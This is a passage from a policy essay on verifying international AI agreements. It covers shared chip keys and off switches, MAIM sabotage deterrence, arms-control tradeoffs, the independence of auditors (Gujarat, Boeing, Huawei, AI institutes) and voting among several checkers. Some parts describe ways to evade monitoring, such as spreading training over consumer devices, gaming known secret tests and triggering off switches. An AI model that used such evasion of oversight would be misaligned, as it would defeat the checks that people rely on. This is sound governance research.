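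Joint licensing leaves no single office for an attacker to seize or a government to capture. If every holder must sign, however, each place that stores a key becomes a weak point, because destroying even one of five keys would end all future licenses. With only two governments, joint licensing is less of a compromise than it seems, because the rival government can still shut down the data center by refusing to sign. A third keyholder and a 2-of-3 rule would prevent this, but the rival and the third party could then license a run that the home government opposed.

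Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could also abuse shared control by writing a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, or by threatening to do so until that country shares its technology. They propose limiting the system to specialized AI chips, keeping it off personal devices, and having states write protections against abuse into their laws or constitutions. A rule that applies to everyone is safer than a license that officials can deny to one user, but some violations depend on facts that a chip can't detect, so governments may want both rules and licenses.

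Requiring several signatures protects against one abusive government, but not against a group of signers with the same interests or a flaw in the device. A hacker who found a way to trigger the off switch could shut down AI services in many countries without any of the keys. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling because whoever controls it would gain leverage. Other researchers have suggested requiring several countries' consent, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

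### What exists in 2026

Some parts of these systems are already in commercial use, including signed firmware, licenses that unlock processor features, and the performance counters in H100s. In April 2026 Ansari found no prototype of a system for several parties to jointly approve training runs, and he rated the idea "speculative", his lowest rating for feasibility. Designers had yet to work out how to manage the keys, who should hold them, what to do if a holder didn't reply, and how long the approvals would delay a run. He rated off switches built into chips one step higher, as technically plausible but still in need of research.

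Petrie and Aarne hoped that flexHEG chips would be ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that if the technology were built into AI chips, it would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer started work until those chips replaced older ones in advanced AI development. If a manufacturer had started when the report appeared, that would have happened between late 2028 and early 2033. To save time, they suggest adapting the network cards that connect AI chips, and they think a research program costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version.

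Governments could start sharing keys before new chips are available. Ordinary signing software can already require both sides' approval before anyone opens a company's stored records or changes the agreed test programs. Mistakes there would do much less damage than a lost key that stopped every AI chip in a country.

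## The case for not sharing verification

Joint inspections, neutral data centers and shared keys require rivals to cooperate on verification before either knows whether the other will keep the rules. Sceptics argue that governments can protect themselves without this cooperation, that they will rarely agree to it, or that it would do harm.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so no great power would let a rival get there first. It would work like this:

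1. Each government spies on the other's AI projects.
2. If it finds a project that could lead to such dominance, it sabotages the project covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. If the project continues, it escalates to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.
4. Because both governments expect this, neither starts such a project.

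The main argument for not sharing verification is that governments already have most of what they would need to check on rivals themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. Most AI companies have weak security, and the largest data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A government that relies on its own spies also doesn't have to persuade a foreign inspector or win a vote before it acts.

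Treaties can make governments slower to act on violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, complains that "Washington typically is loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF treaty gives this complaint some support, since the United States waited five years after first publicly accusing Russia of a violation before leaving the treaty over a Russian missile.

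Sabotage might not stop a determined rival, however. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. A country that expected to either dominate or be dominated would accept such delays. Destroying its data centers would set it back further, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, also see little reason for a threatened country to stop, because it would lose its AI program either way and might as well keep going in the hope that the attack fails.

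*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if companies learned to resist cyberattacks and sabotage, because missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fortifying data centers would slow a rival and reveal its intentions. They also say many of these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM.

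The governments would also have to know when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a large fleet of AIs starts designing its successors without human help. They expect superintelligence to take months or years to follow, which would leave time to respond. They don't think the threat has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. But Abecassis expects companies to automate research gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. He also considers the plan circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry it out.

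### What a government can see alone

Satellite images don't reveal what a data center is computing, and public records leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, located data centers holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million would fill 450 data centers of 10,000 chips each. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of these to China. Some of the rest belong to smaller companies it could identify, but hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, have no known owner. Epoch searched only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies presumably know more.

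A government's spies could find out what a rival's AI chips are doing by hacking the company that runs them. But this would work only while the company's security was weak, and weak security also lets thieves copy the company's models. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

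Arnold also doubts that chips and data centers are reliable signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that took much less money and infrastructure to build than competing American models. Conversely, if China bought many chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of having a forbidden project in any year. Spies would detect a project 80 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without a project. The chance of a true alarm in any year would be 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80), and the chance of a false alarm would be 9.5 percent (0.95 × 0.10), so only 30 percent of alarms would be real. An inspection that exposed nine in ten false alarms, and never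 cleared a real project, would raise this to 81 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to supplement spying eventually. They argue that governments will accept verification only under pressure, which the threat of sabotage could provide. MIRI's draft treaty also keeps force as a last resort. MAIM is therefore a better argument for backing verification with a threat than for doing without it.

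Mazarr would do without both the threats and the limits. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and advance faster in some fields than others, so no single breakthrough would give a country complete dominance. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep watching each other, and make their infrastructure harder to disrupt. James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for calm. He doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or deliver its weapons in other ways.

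If Mazarr and Fearon are right, a government could miss a violation and still have time to catch up, so national intelligence might be good enough. This is a stronger case against sharing than MAIM because it doesn't require anyone to judge when to start a war, but it depends on how quickly a lead can grow. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two countries' AI systems are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be decisive once AI systems do the research themselves. Nobody has evidence that settles this, but the gaps in what satellites and public records show are already measurable.

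### Why willing rivals fail to agree

Two governments may both want to avoid an arms race and still be unable to agree on how to check each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency-security tradeoff, which arises because the inspectors' government could use what they learn in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole reason, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

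In Coe and Vaynman's model, a prover promises not to arm and a verifier rewards it for keeping the promise. In each round, the prover can pay a cost *k* to try to arm in secret, with a chance *λ* of succeeding. The verifier learns of a success at once and detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. Two other quantities matter:

- *S* is what the two states save by having a deal, which is also the most the verifier can offer as a reward.
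- *G* is how much better off the prover would be if it succeeded in arming than if it were caught and punished.

Leaving out the discount on future gains, the prover has no reason to cheat if

*S* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the prover can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 0.5, and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The verifier then has to detect at least 17 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If its satellites already detect 20 percent, the states can make a deal without inspectors. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the verifier must detect 44 percent, so the prover has to let inspectors in for a deal to work.

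Now suppose that any inspection able to detect more than 30 percent would also show the verifier how to win a war. The verifier couldn't credibly promise not to use this knowledge, so the prover would refuse, and the two states would have no deal even though both would be better off with one. In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, however tempting it is to cheat.

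Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at the office that guarded him and had hidden the programs. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count during construction. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain feared they would expose "the nakedness of the land" and make its promise to defend France less credible. During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

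The archives show that officials worried about this tradeoff and often refused inspections because of it, but not how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the tradeoff caused. They also chose the cases for variety rather than at random.

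AI chips have more in common with aircraft factories than with warships. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and occur throughout the economy. Inspectors who examined AI training could learn a great deal about a country's companies and armed forces, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about its tanks and aircraft.

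### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, War on the Rocks, August 2026). The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

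Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, and Daley observes that neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose there were 40 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 7.5 percent chance of finding it and seven a 17.5 percent chance. If five were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 34 and 64 percent. Seven inspections would therefore be much better at detecting a testing program but still poor at detecting a single test, and which of these to worry about is a political choice.

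Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. Protecting a company's secrets leaves more uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps the verifier find violations, but also work out secrets from harmless-looking data, such as power readings that might show when a company was preparing a new model.

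Daley also warns that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." The country in the lead would have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected to keep its advantage. He still considers a limited deal plausible, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, without limiting the size of the runs. This would reduce surprises while allowing both countries to continue.

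The tradeoff is also milder in some places than in others. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could similarly begin with data centers that serve ordinary customers, which contain trade secrets but fewer military secrets. The governments would still have to count the chips at military sites, because otherwise a company could move a forbidden run there.

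A third party could also loosen the constraint by telling the verifier only whether the prover complied. States may fear that this party is biased or that spies have infiltrated it. Equipment that both sides have inspected could replace it and run privacy-preserving checks. Missile inspections are good evidence that inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets. In the INF negotiations, the United States first demanded access to any site at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept this at its own factories. It reached agreement with the Soviet Union after American negotiators found a way to identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

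For AI, this reply still depends on untested technology. Pilot projects have protected confidential test questions and models, but nobody has shown that the equipment could check months of a data center's work if a hostile government tried to defeat it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several technical problems that researchers would have to solve before countries could prove facts about their AI systems to each other. Political opportunities for an agreement may come before the technology is ready. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

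### Slower progress and a club of the powerful

Some opponents think that shared verification would be harmful even if it worked. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI," and in 2026 he warned against letting international dialogue drift toward global governance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND prefer to protect the AI industry against attack, partly to "avoid disrupting U.S. technological progress." Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the American companies planning a common safety body a "cartel."

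Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues for speed on strategic grounds. She thinks the greatest danger is an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before very advanced AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Anything that slows development could prolong this period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps also wants the race to be more transparent, which verification could help with.

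Most of the delay would come from the rule itself, no matter who checks compliance. A limit on training slows development by design, while Daley's declarations would mainly add paperwork and monitoring. Sharing verification adds further delay when several parties have to approve a training run. If five approvers act independently and each has a 90 percent chance of answering within a day, the chance that all five answer in time is 59 percent. If only four of the five approvals are needed, the chance of getting enough answers in time is 92 percent.

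The worry about a cartel is harder to dismiss, because Vaynman and Volpe propose one. They consider a universal treaty unrealistic and want the leading states and companies to agree on ways to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. Members would audit each other's military systems. Other countries would have to adopt the standards if they wanted military AI technology or security guarantees from the members.

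Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because members could get higher prices from government customers, access to restricted markets and public help with compliance costs. A company outside the group would see these as unfair advantages. Vaynman and Volpe cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that denied India sensitive technology until 2008. They also acknowledge that some arrangements could entrench the leading companies and keep out new ones. Such a group would also be a poor judge of its own members, since all of them would profit from keeping its standards convenient.

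However, power would also be concentrated if governments refused to share verification. Under MAIM, countries with strong intelligence services and cyber forces would decide which AI projects could continue, and small countries would have no vote or right of appeal. A shared body could at least publish its rules, separate the inspectors from the judges, and give outsiders seats. Existing institutions show that such limits can work, though not always. American regulators forced the brokers' association to reform after it failed to police its own dealers. The IAEA's inspectors contradicted the American case against Iraq in 2003 but could not prevent the war. Safeguards against the abuse of chip controls have no comparable record, because nobody has yet built a system in which several governments control the same chips.

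## Whether a checker can be independent of the checked

Supporters of company-run checking think expertise and access matter most, and that the companies have more of both than anyone else. Critics reply that whoever appoints and pays the checker shapes the result. Hadfield and Freedman accept both points and add that self-regulation can weaken support for binding laws because it looks like accountability.

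For practical purposes, a checker is independent if it can report a bad result without losing its income or its access. AI audits are too new to show how often checkers can do this, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have an outside environmental audit every year since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

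Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
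2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

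Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues say auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent did.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

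Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. For AI, this suggests that changing whom auditors depend on matters more than finding honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all at once. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work better together. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks.

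### From hundreds of factories to six companies

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the problem they found probably applies to AI and may be worse there. The average audit firm in Gujarat filed eight or nine reports a year, so it could survive losing a client. If three firms audited two AI companies each, losing one client could cost a firm half its income.

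The Gujarat remedies are harder to copy for AI audits. Each visit in Gujarat had a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, so an auditor who falsified readings on ten visits had an 89 percent chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8^10). At the same rate, an auditor who falsified two AI audits in a year, and did no others, would have a 36 percent chance. Somebody would therefore have to recheck nearly every AI audit, which is affordable with six companies but requires qualified people who did not do the first audit. Random assignment would also achieve less if only two or three firms could do the work and all of them hoped to sell other services to the same companies.

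Measurement is another difficulty. Two teams that sample the same chimney with the same instruments should get similar readings, but AI test results depend much more on the tester's choices, as the national AI institutes found in their joint exercises. A skilled tester may find a flaw that the next team misses, so paying AI auditors for agreeing with each other could punish the best of them. It would be fairer to pay them for findings that others can reproduce from their records.

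Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report had consequences. The United States does not license AI models, so better audits there might produce more accurate reports without making any company change its model.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

Aviation regulators in many countries let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work, because these employees know the aircraft best. In the United States, the FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under a program created in 2005, Boeing appoints and manages its own representatives. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says there were about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that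 oversaw them had 45 employees, including 24 engineers.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The work it had first kept for itself and later delegated included safety documents for MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

Boeing's representatives had the access and knowledge that supporters of delegation promise, and some noticed problems. They raised these inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing's managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would not get too many questions. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the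 consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's staff were under pressure too. In a later survey, 56 percent of respondents in its certification branch said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff in the FAA's wider safety organization responded, so discontented employees may be overrepresented.

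The committee staff had political reasons to be critical, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2021. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's arrangement also did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. Delegation can therefore fail even if everyone follows the procedure. As a regulator delegates more work, it also has fewer people who can judge that work, so it becomes less able to notice the failure.

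In July 2026 the FAA (2026) gave Boeing back the task of issuing the final certificate that an individual 737 MAX or 787 is safe to fly. Before that, the two had issued these certificates in alternate weeks, and over eight months the FAA had seen comparable production quality in both sets. This comparison is better evidence than a company's reputation. But Boeing knew about it, and checking a finished plane against an approved design is easier than judging a new design. An AI company could earn the right to run routine tests by matching an outsider's results for some months, while outsiders continued to test new capabilities.

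### Huawei's staff under British supervision

Britain had more reason for suspicion when it relied on employees of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury, near Oxford, where its staff looked for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British phone networks. In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended that the staff work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, instead.

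The UK National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), concluded that the center's staff should stay with Huawei. Outsiders would have had more trouble getting the code, partly because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. But the review recommended that GCHQ lead the selection of senior staff, and that an oversight board be set up with a chair from GCHQ and a deputy chair from Huawei. If the board could not agree, GCHQ would decide. The center's staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers.

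Although they worked for Huawei, these employees reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies in 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, which Britain's cyber security agency did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. All the board's members, including the Huawei executive, agreed to the report.

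But the center could not make Huawei improve. The company had made no material progress on the problems reported a year earlier, so the board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The center's staff also couldn't confirm that the code they examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning code into finished software was too disorderly to reproduce. The enclave pilots for AI models left a similar gap.

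The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* found that in 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the center reported and supplied matching code for eight product versions. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the company's engineering.

The 2021 report also shows how the center still depended on Huawei. The company agreed the center's budget and was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the center requested that year. It was also late in renewing the letter that gave the director authority over money and staff. A contractual matter limited the British government's choice of products to test. The board concluded that the center had stayed independent and that the late deliveries had done no harm. The board relied partly on yearly audits by Ernst & Young, but had told the auditors not to judge whether the overall arrangement was appropriate.

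The board had no power over what phone companies bought. In July 2020 the government advised them to stop buying certain Huawei products, because new American sanctions would make the equipment harder to assess.

Boeing and Huawei both paid the people who checked their products, so payment alone can't explain why the results were so different. The Huawei center reported directly to the phone companies and the British government, while Boeing's representatives had to go through managers who wanted the plane approved. Britain also had less reason to protect Huawei than the United States had to protect Boeing, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the oversight board. A similar board in China might have been more forgiving.

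### Testers who need the companies' goodwill

Government testers do not take fees from AI companies, but they usually need the companies' permission to test a model. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had given the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety commitments, but the institute had no legal power to demand the model earlier. A tester that depends on permission might soften a report to keep its access to the next model, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

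Private testers face similar conflicts. When the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report because METR had received confidential information. METR disclosed this, so readers could take it into account. By contrast, when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, most people didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of the answers. The score may have been fair, but outsiders couldn't consider the conflict when judging it. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner.

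Government institutes also recruit from AI companies. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British one, had both worked at OpenAI. Excluding people like them would leave few qualified candidates. The British review of the Huawei center found a shortage of security specialists in 2013. The prospect of a future job at an AI company may be a greater problem than past employment at one, since these companies pay far more than governments. An institute could bar its staff for a year or two from joining any company they had tested, but this would make recruitment even harder.

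### Testers who serve a competing state

A government can also want its own companies to win. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, announced that it had helped OpenAI find and fix two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. It presented this as a successful collaboration. Later that month it published an evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek that emphasized their shortcomings. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

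Both sets of findings may be accurate, and others can test DeepSeek's claims because the company publishes its model weights. But the Chinese government would have little reason to accept CAISI as a neutral judge, especially since the center says it will advocate for American interests abroad.

The US government is also a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026 it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. A tester that answers to such a government could face pressure to go easy on a favored supplier or to be harsh with one that has fallen out with officials.

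### Who selects, pays and dismisses

The arrangements give the checked party different kinds of influence:

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who releases the findings | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant, on dates set in advance | The auditor, to the plant and regulator | The plant; the regulator can withdraw certificates |
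| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central pool | As before, plus unannounced rechecks | As before | The regulator |
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's managers, to the FAA | Boeing |
| Huawei center | GCHQ leads for senior staff | Huawei | Huawei, with agreed deadlines | The oversight board, publicly | Huawei; staff also go if they fail government vetting |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company |
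| National AI institutes | The government | The government | Usually the AI company, voluntarily | The institute, within confidentiality agreements | The government; the company can end access |

The Huawei center suggests that a company can safely pay for checking if someone else helps choose the checkers and controls what happens to their findings. Control over access to records is harder to take from the company than either of these powers, because the company holds the records. A law could require the company to give access, or the company could agree to hand over specific records by set deadlines before anyone knew what the audit would find.

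The power to dismiss an auditor can influence it even if nobody uses that power, because the auditor may soften a report to avoid dismissal. An AI company could hire its auditor for a fixed term that only a public supervisor could cut short. Long terms might make the auditor too friendly with the company, which is a reason for Gujarat's three-year limit. But if only two or three firms were qualified, companies would soon have to return to a previous auditor.

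Two governments would need a way to choose auditors for each other's companies. They could start with a list of qualified firms, let each side strike out the ones it trusted least, and draw lots among the rest. They could pay the auditors from a common fund and agree that neither side could dismiss an auditor without the other's consent. This would work only if the list included firms from outside both countries, and there are few of those.

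### What the first AI audits could settle

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the six signatories of the White House accord agreed their deadline with a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. If the audits follow a common format, they could provide the first direct evidence on whether auditors chosen by companies are too lenient.

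The clearest test would be for a second auditor not chosen by the company to repeat part of each audit with the same access. If both auditors found about as many serious problems, the case for company-run checking would be much stronger. If the second auditor usually found more, AI auditing would probably have the same problem as auditing in Gujarat.

Even six comparisons could be informative. If chosen and assigned auditors were equally strict and there were no ties, the chance that the assigned auditor would be stricter in all six cases is 1 in 64. The chance that it would be stricter in at least five is 7 in 64, or 11 percent, so that result would be much weaker evidence. It would help if one company chose a firm that was also assigned to another company, because a difference in the firm's strictness would then be unlikely to come from a difference in skill.

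The auditors' records would also be useful. Large differences between an auditor's draft and final reports might mean that the company had pressed for changes. Test scores that often fell just below a company's own danger threshold would be suspicious, as similar audit results were in Gujarat. If a model later caused an incident, investigators could check whether the auditor had missed the warning signs, never had access to them, or reported them to directors who did nothing. The companies' board committees could release much of this information without revealing model weights or code.

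## Whether several checkers reach a better verdict

Suppose three bodies check the example data center with 10,000 H100s: the home regulator, a team from the rival government and an international agency. Each has an 80 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm at a site that followed the rules. If their errors are independent, their joint accuracy depends on how many must agree to declare a violation.

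If one accusation is enough, a violation escapes only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent, of the time. But a compliant site then stays clear only if none of the three makes a mistake, so the chance of a false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3 percent. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the checkers catch only 0.8^3, or 51.2 percent, of violations. A majority verdict needs two or three accusers, so its chance of catching a violation is 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2 + 0.8^3, or 89.6 percent. The last column below shows how often an accusation would be right if 1 percent of sites had broken the rule:

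| Rule | Violations caught | False alarms at compliant sites | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 7% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 56% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 98% |

In 10,000 checks, about 100 would involve a violation. If an accusation from any one of the three checkers were enough, they would catch 99 of these violations but also accuse about 1,400 compliant sites. If a majority had to agree, they would catch 90 and wrongly accuse 72 sites. Only majority voting both catches more violations and makes fewer false accusations than a single checker.

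Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided each is right more often than wrong. A majority of five such checkers would catch 94.2 percent of violations and raise false alarms at 0.1 percent of compliant sites. But the effect reverses when violations are so hard to find that each checker will probably miss them. If each has a 40 percent chance of noticing a hidden data center, a majority of three will notice it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of five 32 percent. At least one of three would notice it 78 percent of the time, so a majority vote is a poor way to decide whether to open an investigation.

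Split votes are also informative. When two of the three checkers accuse a site and the third clears it, the accusation is right 35 percent of the time. When only one accuses, it is right 0.7 percent of the time, which is less than the 1 percent chance before anyone checked, because the two clearances outweigh the accusation. These figures assume that all three checkers are equally well informed, but a lone accuser may be the only one who visited the right building.

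### Three opinions from one source

If all three checkers rely on the same chip records, and those records fail to show a violation 10 percent of the time, no voting rule can catch more than 90 percent of violations, however many checkers are added. Letting any one of the three accuse would catch 89.3 percent instead of 99.2 percent.

A shared source can also lead all the checkers to accuse an innocent party. If the records wrongly indicate a violation at 2 percent of compliant sites, and all three checkers believe them, a unanimous accusation will be right only about 20 percent of the time instead of 98 percent.

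Checkers are more independent if they use different equipment, staff and data. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of evidence to be "largely independent", but some tricks would defeat several layers at once. They note that a company that could spread its training over thousands of consumer devices would evade the chip features, cable taps and power sensors, because all three monitor specialized AI chips. Whistleblowers might still reveal the project, since it would probably need many accomplices.

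Staff who might report a violation can share a weakness too. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4 in OpenAI's list. If 287 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. But a government could threaten them all at once, or choose only loyal people for the project. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblower programs to be useful in open settings such as academic research, but not for military or secret government projects.

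They also suggest combining measures that make up for each other's known flaws. Confidential computing fails if someone tampers with the chip, so the parties could monitor the chips from the factory onward. Monitoring doesn't independently check what the chips calculated, but it makes the results of confidential computing harder to corrupt. They also want each major government to keep its own secret tests, so that a company that has learned one government's questions can't prepare its model for all of them.

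Checkers who share their findings too early lose some independence, because one may trust another's verdict instead of looking carefully. They could avoid this by exchanging cryptographic commitments to their verdicts before discussing the case. Each would then have to reach a conclusion alone, and none could later pretend to have agreed with the others.

### Inspectors against intelligence agencies in Iraq

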